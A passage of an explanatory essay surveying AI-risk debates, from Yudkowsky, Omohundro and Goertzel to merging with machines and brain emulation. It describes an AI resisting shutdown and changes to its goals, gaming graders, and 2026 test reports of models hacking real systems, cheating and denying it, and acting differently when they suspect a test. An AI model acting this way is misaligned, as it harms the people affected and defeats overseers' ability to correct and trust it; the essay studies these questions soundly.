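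He has admitted part of this. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He accepted that AI had become powerful without recursive self-improvement, but denied ever claiming that AI would reach the human level that way. His posts from 2008 partly support this denial. In one, he allowed that programmers might push an AI that barely understands itself up to average human ability, but added that this would count against him to some degree. He ruled out such an AI continuing to improve smoothly, well past the level of a very smart human, without an explosion. By 2026 AI had outdone experts in parts of mathematics and programming while people still directed most of its development, which is some evidence against that prediction. The prediction has not clearly failed, because AI is still worse than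 people at some of the judgement that research requires.

Deep learning also weakened the barrier that Yudkowsky expected between different AIs. Most leading language models have similar designs, and all of them produce text. A developer can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, without knowing anything about the other model's internal concepts. Distillation is one of the information leaks that Hanson's argument relied on.

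Training costs too much for a takeover to come from somebody's basement, and the expense makes the leading projects large and visible. But it also limits the race to the few companies that can afford the chips, far fewer than in Hanson's worldwide economy of firms.

### How large a lead is in 2026

No AI company is far ahead in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models at or near the front, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are roughly level. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. So far this looks much more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's.

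But a lead of a few months is worth more when research speeds up. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined uploaded researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, for whom a fifty-minute lead would amount to almost a year of work. The same arithmetic applies to much smaller speedups. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. If AI doubles the pace of progress once a company reaches a certain point, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress before its rival reaches that point. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, the leader makes five years' worth. A lead that large may be decisive, even though the companies are still six months apart.

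This calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Leaks would shorten the gap, and in Burtsev's model two companies could sustain an acceleration only by learning from each other. However, companies have growing reasons to stop leaks, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. The leading companies also keep stronger models for their own use than they sell, so comparisons of public models can miss a lead in the systems that do the research, where it would matter most.

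## Why friendliness would have to be built in

A project that pulls far ahead endangers everyone else only if its machine, or the people who control it, have bad goals. Yudkowsky and his allies think a superintelligence would probably have bad goals unless its designers took great care to prevent it. Their argument, assembled from several chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses*, runs:

1. Possible minds differ from one another far more than human minds do.
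2. Greater intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its goals, but doesn't make those goals good for humans.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and keep its goal unchanged.
4. Human values are complex and hard to specify, so a designer who tries to write them down will probably leave out something important.
5. In an intelligence explosion, people would have little time to correct the mistake before the machine could resist them.
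6. So designers have to give the machine good goals before the explosion starts.

Only the fifth step depends on an intelligence explosion. The other steps apply equally to a machine that takes fifty years to surpass humans, but people could watch such a machine fail in small ways and repair it. In an explosion, they might have to get the machine's goals right on the first attempt.

### The variety of possible minds

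In his chapter "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people underestimate how strange a mind could be. If a complex organ needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only one animal in 1,024 has all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour the organ until most of the genes are already common. Complex machinery, including the human brain, is therefore nearly identical throughout a species. People evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in those people's place, which works because everyone has the same kind of brain.

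The habit persists even when people know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told participants stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. Participants who retold the stories gave Uncomp human limitations, though to a lesser degree than other participants did with God.

In their chapter, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox, of the Singularity Institute, describe a mind as a function that turns everything it has perceived and done so far into its next action. There are infinitely many such functions. For any mind that a computer could run, there are others whose behaviour that mind could never learn to predict. Yampolskiy and Fox also question whether a superintelligence would cooperate with people out of self-interest. Cooperation benefits rough equals, but a superintelligence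 might need nothing that humans could offer and could escape any punishment.

Proponents of the friendliness-focused account make an exception for machines derived from humans, such as whole brain emulations (detailed software copies of particular brains), which would start with human traits. Language models aren't emulations, but they learn from human writing, so they aren't random picks from the space of possible minds either. The size of that space shows that friendliness isn't guaranteed, but not how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce it.

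Yudkowsky calls it the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to conclude that an AI will do something because it could. In his example, someone argues that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out whether the machine's goals would lead it to build them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will cure diseases or wipe out humanity because it could.

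Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also of the institute, define intelligence in their chapter as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, whatever the goals are. They criticize the AI researcher Storrs Hall for suggesting that machines may be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. That correlation may depend on human brains and societies, and there is no reason to expect it in machines. But their definition alone can't settle whether more intelligent machines would be more moral, because although it allows any goal to go with any level of ability, the methods people use to make AI more capable might also affect its goals.

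### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, supplies the motive that the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy leaves out. His chapter considers a rational agent, which chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s).

Here s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is its probability if the agent does a, and U(s) measures how well the outcome meets the agent's goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. If its owner tries to unplug it, allowing this has an expected utility of 0, while resisting with a 10 per cent chance of success has an expected utility of 100. The robot therefore resists, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

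The same calculation gives the robot a reason to avoid any change to its goal. If its owner changes the goal so that it spends half its time on checkers, it will win only 500 games of chess, which is worse by its present goal. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other computers, and to rob people at cash machines for money to buy more. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". A machine can act against them, but it then does worse by the standard of its own goal.

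Prohibiting bad behaviour one case at a time does not remove the motive. If the designers penalize the robot for coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people just outside that distance. If they forbid it to take money by force, it can hire someone else to do so.

In a sharp reply, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who had written a book on moral machines, objected that Omohundro's agent is the selfish maximizer of twentieth-century economics, which describes neither evolution nor human behaviour well. They pointed out that even bacteria cooperate, and that real organisms often do well with simple rules of thumb. If Omohundro's phrase "as rational as possible" covers those rules too, they argued, his theory predicts nothing. They also accused him of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, since it is far from clear that a robot would win more games by robbing people.

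The last charge is unfair, because Omohundro does give the robot a motive. But Allen and Wallach are right that crime may not help the robot. If the police would catch and dismantle it, it wins more games by obeying the law, and Omohundro himself expects evenly matched agents to prefer peace because fighting wastes resources. His theory therefore predicts that a weak machine will behave well but a strong one with the same goal may not, which makes the theory hard to test safely. Their doubt about rationality is more serious, since a system that doesn't pursue any goal consistently may not have these drives.

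### Why human values are hard to specify

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful, extremely literal genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles people give it, throughout the universe and forever. They think a superintelligence would be similar, and they go through some principles that philosophers and engineers have proposed.

| Principle | What a literal superintelligence might do |
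|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimize human suffering | Painlessly kill everyone |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Never harm a human | Find no permitted action when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

A better list might be possible, but Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that people know their own values well enough to write one. In one experiment they cite, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes handed them the other photograph by sleight of hand and asked why they had chosen it. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons, such as liking her smile, even when the woman they had chosen was solemn.

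The alternative is to let the machine learn values from examples, which Good suggested in 1982. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about an army neural network that was trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified new test photographs perfectly, then failed in the army's own trials. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal, but neural networks do fail in this way.

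He applies it to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines would then learn to produce it. While such a machine is weak, pleasing people may be its easiest way to produce smiles, so every test goes well. A superintelligence might have an easier way, such as covering the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the tank story doesn't apply to learning from rewards in general. He had also replaced the proposal in 2004 with a system in which people's agreement helps teach the machine what happiness is. That would catch the crudest mistakes, but not one that appears only after the machine has options that nobody could test.

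Language models have made part of this problem easier, because they can generate explanations of why people who ask for happiness don't mean tiny smiling faces. In Yudkowsky's view, however, a machine may accurately represent what its designers meant and still not be guided by it, because it acts on the goal they actually gave it.

In a printed comment, Allen compared Yudkowsky's advice to telling investors to buy low and sell high, because it was hard to fault but gave engineers nothing to act on. He complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing newer than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and skipped over how AI would become superhuman. Allen rightly argued that the route matters, because an AI descended from self-driving cars would pose different risks from one descended from military robots. Yudkowsky's chapter says little about training a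 system on human language, the route developers took, but its warning about misleading tests still applies to such systems.

The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú rejected everything Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about ethics. He argued that each community bases its moral code on its own ideas, so there are no true values for a machine to discover. He added that feelings depend on the body, so superintelligent machines with different bodies would have an ethics of their own. His first objection only partly applies, because Muehlhauser and Helm set aside whether morality has a foundation and ask what people want. The objection still matters when a machine has to combine the wishes of people who disagree. His second objection supports their conclusion, since an ethics that machines develop for themselves may not suit humans.

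### Goals that survive self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the task of making friendly AI into three parts. Someone has to choose a good goal, and the AI has to keep that goal while it rewrites itself. The hardest part, in his view, is designing a goal that doesn't automatically lead to disaster. For example, an AI whose goal is to have its reward button pressed might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers that record its total reward.

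A common objection is that any constraint is useless because a superintelligence could delete it from its own code. Yudkowsky replies that being able to change a goal doesn't give the machine a reason to change it. A person who doesn't want to kill would refuse a pill that makes murder enjoyable. The chess robot resists a change of goal for the same reason, so whether a machine's tendency to protect its goals helps or harms people depends on whether those goals are good.

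An AI might still change its goals by accident. If each rewrite had a 0.1 per cent chance of damaging the goal, the goal would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. If the chance of damage were one in a million, the goal would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving. Yudkowsky hoped formal proof could make rewrites that reliable. When engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, they choose the intermediate steps of the proof, a program fills in the details and a simple checker confirms every line. An AI might combine the engineers' insight with the checker's accuracy.

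But a proof needs an exact statement of what is being proved, and nobody has one for "good for humans". A proof is even harder for current models, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training and their goal isn't written anywhere in the code.

Omohundro's proposed "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy starts with less ambitious proofs. Engineers would first build limited systems that provably run only on certain hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed amount of energy, and that switch themselves off if anything unexpected happens. These systems would then help design stronger ones. The strategy would replace the single attempt with a series of smaller ones, provided that the limited systems were useful enough and nobody else skipped the early stages.

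### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI the goal of working out what people would want under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A grants his request but doesn't help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition.

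Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to all of humanity. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky was wary of programming in anyone's favourite political system, because a machine that had to impose communism could not reconsider when it saw the results. An extrapolated volition would allow for people learning that they had been wrong.

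The AI would have to judge how far to trust its own extrapolation. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it cautious:

- Spread is uncertainty about what someone would want, as when a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting the banana and also about not getting it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

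A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent, so agreement is not a majority vote. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

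These safeguards depend on an AI that already interprets people faithfully. He himself calls writing the procedure as an ordinary program "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", so a generally intelligent AI would have to learn it. Its designers would then face the original problem of making that AI try to learn the right thing.

Human wishes may also conflict, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes. Muehlhauser and Helm, who recommend this family of theories, suggest that better information would bring people closer to agreement. Their example is a Christian and a Muslim who both learn that their god does not exist. Many believers would say that the example settles the main disagreement before the extrapolation begins. Muehlhauser and Helm also leave open whose values should count, which method to use and whether the AI could run the extrapolation without doing unacceptable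 harm. If the wishes did not agree, the AI would do very little, which is safe in itself but would not stop a rival's less careful machine.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed one improvement over the institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on words such as "good" without defining them. He objected that the proposal still discounted politics before the singularity. This is a good objection because the people who build the AI decide how to extrapolate, and everyone else has reason to want a say in that. Yudkowsky soon considered the 2004 version obsolete. According to the LessWrong Wiki, he thought he had conflated two subjects, a starting procedure for a friendly AI and a description of a nice place to live.

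### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had held the title of research director at the Singularity Institute, which helped to fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog. When he later described his work on a blog, some readers replied that building such an AI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. Goertzel (2010) answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He could find no clear written argument for their view, so he reconstructed one from four claims: that a random mind would probably be unfriendly, that human values are fragile, that a sudden takeoff is fairly likely, and that such a takeoff would probably end badly unless it began from a provably friendly design.

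He found the first claim plausible, although he wondered whether broad experience of the world might make an intelligent being less willing to crush others. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and survived. This doesn't fully answer Muehlhauser and Helm, who worry less about values changing than about a designer leaving some of them out.

Goertzel thought a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual, and so far it has been. He had no firm view on the fourth claim and thought nobody could have one before experimenting with early AI.

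He also doubted that anyone could prove a powerful AI safe, because such a proof would depend on our current understanding of physics, and "friendliness" is too vague to be a mathematical goal. He suspected that any intelligence efficient enough to build would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might have been provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power. He called coherent extrapolated volition "incredibly infeasible" and thought an AI would learn human values best by living among people.

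So Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, study how they behave, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. People could then decide whether to go further. He worried more that malicious people would misuse early AI than that it would suddenly transform itself. Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the dispute in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), starting from their agreement that humanity was on a risky course in any case.

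Goertzel's best point is that showing a disaster to be possible does not show it to be likely. AI developers have also worked much as he recommended, learning from one generation of systems before building the next. The greatest weakness of his method, which Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example illustrates, is that a toddler-level AI's good behaviour may reveal little about what the same goals would lead to in a superintelligence.

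### Whether the argument still needs an explosion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" in the title is superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They now rely mainly on how AI is trained, rather than on the number of possible minds. They argue that engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it, adjusting huge numbers of parameters until the outputs score well, and that nobody can tell which goals this produces. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food and ended up with people who invent calorie-free sweeteners.

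An intelligence explosion plays a smaller part in the book than in Yudkowsky's earlier work, though Yudkowsky and Soares still say that humanity gets only one real attempt, because tests on an AI too weak to take over cannot show what it would do if it were strong enough. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this conclusion had originally depended on a sudden explosion, which the book did not properly defend. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly objected that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could overpower humanity.

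Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the threshold, but it does change how much people know when they reach it. Earlier tests are a reasonable guide if the first dangerous system is only slightly more capable than one people have studied for a year, but they may be nearly worthless if it is a thousand times more capable than anything people have studied. Without an explosion, the argument still supports the claim that the danger is serious, but not the near-certainty in the book's title.

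Paul Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be gradual rather than sudden, but he also thinks that AI may take over. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, which can teach them to game the grading.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of its tasks when it works honestly. When it cheats, its work looks successful 90 per cent of the time, but the grader catches a fifth of those cases. Cheating then passes 72 per cent of the time, so training reinforces it. If the grader caught half of those cases, cheating would pass only 45 per cent of the time, and training would favour honest work. As tasks become harder for people to check, training becomes more likely to reinforce cheating. In the extreme case, a capable model could secure its scores by taking control of whatever assigns them,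 like the AI with the reward button.

### How current models behave

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, though no harm resulted. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

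The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

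This is good evidence that a model can state what people value and still act against it. The model also pursued a narrow task by means that nobody wanted, as the chess robot does. The same behavior is much weaker evidence for the rest of Omohundro's drives, because the testers had asked for hacking and the known misconduct served that task rather than a lasting hold on power.

Models also break rules in less dramatic ways. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on AISI's hacking tests, where cheating meant taking a shortcut that the rules banned or that went outside the task. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 11.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1 per cent. When the testers asked afterwards, most models would not admit wrongdoing.

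CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that its researchers blame training methods. That fits Christiano's explanation and suggests that developers can do something about the problem.

Serious misconduct by AI agents seems to be rare. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception, but a list of incidents doesn't show how often agents behave well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a better idea of how common misconduct is. In four earlier tests, Claude models had broken into real systems after the testers wrongly told them they had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

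In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to misbehave, so the rate of four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it can. In the British test, where there was an opportunity, the rate was 9 in 43. However, when AISI checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, it confirmed no cases.

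Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same puzzle in their debate on Patel's podcast, since today's models mostly behave well. This good behavior is strong evidence against the idea that AI is like a random mind, because a random mind would be unlikely to answer questions politely. It is much weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, because a weak machine with bad goals would also have reasons to behave well.

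Evidence from models that believe nobody is watching would help distinguish the two explanations, but it is getting harder to collect. In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were in a test.

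## Merging with machines as the alternative

Kurzweil expects people to become the superintelligence themselves, rather than face a separate one whose goals they had to get right in advance. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he counts non-biological intelligence that comes out of human civilization as human.

Kurzweil calls the dangers of AI profound and writes that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". For nanotechnology, he describes a safeguard in which tiny self-copying machines must fetch their copying instructions from a central server, but he thinks schemes of this kind won't work for AI. He found Yudkowsky's proposals useful for discussion, but thought nobody could yet guarantee that future AI would have human values.

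Kurzweil's hope rests on his expectation that the AI will be inside people's bodies and brains. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard quotes his conclusion that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". On another occasion, Kurzweil said that a civilization merging with its machines needs to embody the best human values. He admitted that this was not foolproof, but said it "is really the best we can do".

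The 2024 book keeps this outlook. Kurzweil thinks people cannot comprehend the change with their present intelligence, but he expects them to enhance their cognition "quickly enough to adapt". A review in *New Book* criticizes his remark that "society will adapt", arguing that optimism taken this far becomes fatalism.

Hibbard asks which of "us" the AI will be. He expects the rich and powerful to merge with machines first, and everyone else to follow only with their permission. The same reasoning would imply that nuclear weapons need no regulation because "we" build and control them. Hibbard's objection holds even if the technology works perfectly, because some people want to dominate others, and a superintelligence that faithfully reflected their values could be a disaster for everyone else.

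### Brain–computer interfaces

Kurzweil's main route to merging with machines is a direct link between the brain and computers. He told Science Friday that the limited size of the brain keeps people from getting smarter, while computing in the cloud keeps expanding. With an interface, people could do part of their thinking in the cloud, and the results would appear in their minds without any typing. Such a device would have to read from and write to a great many neurons, and be safe enough for healthy people to want it.

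Existing implants do much less. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, who can move a cursor with his mind. In November 2026 the company announced that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's earlier work. One participant, who has the paralysing disease ALS, can type using only brain signals. This is a large gain for people with paralysis, but it restores a lost ability and does not make anyone more intelligent.

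Neuralink's present device reads the brain through fine wires, and every wire displaces tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design that might avoid this. Surgeons would place neurons on the surface of the brain after growing them outside the body, and the neurons would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would carry signals back. The patent only describes a design and is not evidence that the interface works in people.

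### Whole brain emulation

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, wants to copy the brain instead of extending it. In his chapter of the book edited by Eden and colleagues, he argues for "substrate-independent minds", which could run on more than one kind of hardware. The most conservative way to make one is whole brain emulation. Researchers would identify which details of the brain matter, record them from one person's brain, and rebuild them in a computer.

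Koene uses an example about dishwashers to explain how emulation differs from an ordinary brain simulation, and why only an emulation could preserve a particular person. Suppose fifty programs each control a dishwasher's temperature in a different way. A simulation is like a fifty-first program, written by someone who has watched the others work and seen a few random lines of each. An emulation is like a line-by-line rewrite of one of the fifty.

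Koene, writing in 2012, also presents emulation as a safer course than trying to build a friendly AI. He considers an AI that is both general and permanently friendly a contradiction, because a general AI has to learn, and learning can change its goals. He would rather rely on the balance that protects people from one another now, in which no one can dominate the rest for long because others of similar intelligence respond. Uploaded people could keep up with machines and preserve this balance. But Koene accepts that uploads, like AI, could run on faster hardware and copy themselves easily. One uploaded person with a million copies could therefore upset the balance.

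Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist, doubts in the same volume that anyone can copy a brain this way. A single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and its structure changes as the brain learns. A brain also needs years of development in a body. Bray cites a 2009 IBM simulation with a billion neurons, which could not tell day from night even though its makers compared it to a cat's brain. He also recalls a 2010 talk on how close scientists were to reverse engineering the brain, at which a man on a stretcher asked why, in that case, ALS was still incurable.

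Koene replies that repairing a system is often harder than replacing it, which is why engineers don't mend faulty chips. He adds that large simulations of generic neurons are a separate project from copying a real brain. In his view, a copy doesn't need all the biochemistry if it reproduces how each neuron responds to its inputs. For example, if a molecule switches many neurons between two modes, a single bit in the program could do the same.

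This is a good answer for chemistry whose effects are simple and quick, but a weaker one for slow changes, such as those that come with learning. Koene himself warns that a short recording could miss some of what a neuron can do, and that stimulating the brain to reveal more would change it.

Nobody has yet tested his answer on a complete brain. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. No one has recorded the whole brain of any organism neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

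A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many as the fly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. Imaging the brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At the same cost per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $14 trillion to $43 trillion. Nearly all of that is for checking, which AI might learn to do, so affordable emulation may have to wait for better AI.

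The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project, said a human brain could be built in ten years.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce, also writing in Eden and colleagues' volume, expects people to improve themselves by rewriting their genes. He concedes that choosing genes for children would take hundreds or thousands of years to produce superintelligence. He thinks adults could get there faster by editing their own genes, using AI to predict the results. People made more intelligent by one round of editing would be better at planning the next, as in Good's loop but with humans instead of machines improving themselves.

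Pearce's own example shows how hard this could be. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person could make a second edit to raise their pain threshold.

In a printed reply, Illah Nourbakhsh recalls that roboticists tried something similar in the 1980s. They built simple behaviours first and added more complex ones on top, but each new layer disrupted the ones below. By the fourth layer, the side effects had overwhelmed the original work. Nourbakhsh expects genetic editors to spend more and more of their time undoing unintended consequences, unless they have a simulator that can accurately predict how a whole person will turn out.

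Pearce agrees that proper trials in people would take decades. Doctors now use gene editing to treat some inherited diseases, but nobody has shown that it makes a healthy adult more intelligent. Editing embryos would be even slower, since a child conceived in 2026 will not turn 20 until about 2047.

Unlike Kurzweil, Pearce does not trust human values as they are, so his route involves redesigning them rather than designing a machine's values. He sees unmodified human nature as the greatest threat to the future of life, and notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He would like to give everyone a stronger form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. A superintelligence that felt all pain as its own would not wantonly hurt anyone, but Pearce adds that it need not favour humans in particular,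 and he doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form.

### If AI arrives first

Merging with machines cannot protect people from a dangerous AI that exists before the means of merging. Kurzweil's own schedule has this problem, because he expects superhuman AI to help people build the interfaces. The publisher's summary of his 2024 book puts superintelligence in the 2030s and direct links between brains and AI by 2045, so superintelligent machines could exist for several years, perhaps more than ten, before people could merge with them. If those machines were willing to build safe brain implants for everyone, somebody would already have made them friendly.

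Koene proposed speeding up work on emulation, because that is easier to influence than the behaviour of every AI project. He saw no need to wait for superhuman AI, since human researchers could understand and solve each part of the problem. This plan was more promising in 2012 than it is now. Human emulation may take a few decades, and even Erdil, a fairly cautious forecaster, expects full automation sooner than that.

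Even if people merged with machines in time, the human might be the slower part of the pair. Suppose an AI makes a decision in one second and its human partner needs a minute to check it. If the human checks every decision, the pair takes 61 times as long as the AI alone. If the human checks one in a hundred, the pair takes only 1.6 times as long, but the AI makes the other 99 decisions unchecked. Competition would push people towards checking less.

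Kurzweil would reply that the human partner would think faster too, with much of that thinking done in the cloud. This removes the delay, but the added hardware must then have human values as well.

### Whether human values would survive

Koene argues that a learning AI's goals will drift, and he warns that a small drift can grow into a large one, as a slight push can make a distant asteroid miss the Earth. The argument also applies to uploads, although he doesn't draw that conclusion. He wants uploaded people to have access to every operation in their minds, so that they can experiment even with what they find rewarding.

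His safeguard is to test each change briefly and reverse it if necessary. People could then undo changes they regret, but some changes would also stop them from feeling regret. Someone who had taken Yudkowsky's pill that makes murder enjoyable might see no reason to reverse its effect.

In another chapter of the book, the philosopher David Roden considers descendants so changed that they no longer belong to the human world, by which he means the network of people, languages, tools and institutions that depend on one another. In his "disconnection thesis", a descendant becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to function outside that network. It doesn't have to lose an essential human quality, because Roden sees no need to assume that one exists.

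Some posthumans might think without anything like sentences, and so have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. Others might be swarms of processors with no single self. Such a being might not experience its life as going well or badly, and ideas like personal autonomy might not apply to it.

Roden thinks, however, that humans might be able to understand and judge posthumans. The separation might happen gradually, and beings that could think like both humans and posthumans might interpret between them. But he thinks people can judge posthumans only once posthumans exist, so anyone who wants to judge them has a reason to help create them or to become one.

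He considers the objection that this is reckless. A rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology. A more moderate rule requires some evidence of danger, and he argues that this evidence will appear only when the technology is nearly ready. His answer works for changes that people can stop or reverse, but it fails if the first posthumans are powerful enough to resist, because people would then learn too late whether the posthumans were dangerous.

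### Whether an upload is the same person

Koene thinks a person's identity lies more in a characteristic way of taking in and using experience than in particular memories, so an emulation that worked the same way would preserve that identity. He also wants the transfer to maintain continuity.

The possibility of copying makes it hard to claim that a person would survive by being uploaded. If a scanner could record a brain without harming it, the upload would wake up in a computer while the original person went on living. Both would have the same character and memories. But the original would probably not agree to die just because the copy existed, which suggests that making a copy is not the same as surviving.

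Chalmers considers a gradual alternative, in which doctors replace one per cent of a brain with working circuits every month. After a hundred months the whole brain is artificial, but there is no obvious month in which the person died. This makes it more plausible that the person survives, but doesn't prove it, since many small changes can add up to a large one. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for consciousness, an upload that is only a program would have no experiences.

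Whether a software copy of a person is still that person matters a great deal to someone who hopes to live on as software. It matters much less for everyone else's safety, because a copy with a kind person's values would treat others kindly either way.

### What merger would have to achieve

For merger to make friendliness unnecessary as a separate engineering problem, all of the following would have to be true:

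1. People can merge before any separate machine is able to overpower them.
2. Merged people keep up with machines that have no human part.
3. The human part goes on deciding what the whole system does.
4. Human values survive repeated changes to the mind that holds them.
5. The first people to merge treat everyone else well.

Kurzweil's own figures make the third condition especially hard to meet. He expects people to add millions of times the computing power of their brains, so the biological part would do less than a millionth of the computing. Its values would govern the machine part only if engineers had designed the machine part to follow them, which would require solving the friendliness problem.

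Emulation has an advantage here because an upload starts with a person's values, so nobody has to write them down. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during the critical period. This is the strongest argument for merger as a route to safety, but it requires a working human emulation before superintelligence arrives, and nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of a fly.

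## Speeding up, slowing down or carrying on: what each side recommends

If people can't count on merging with machines before superintelligence arrives, governments and companies have to decide how fast AI should develop. Their advisers disagree mostly because they hold different beliefs about how fast AI could improve, whether one project could pull ahead, and whether machines' values would suit humans.

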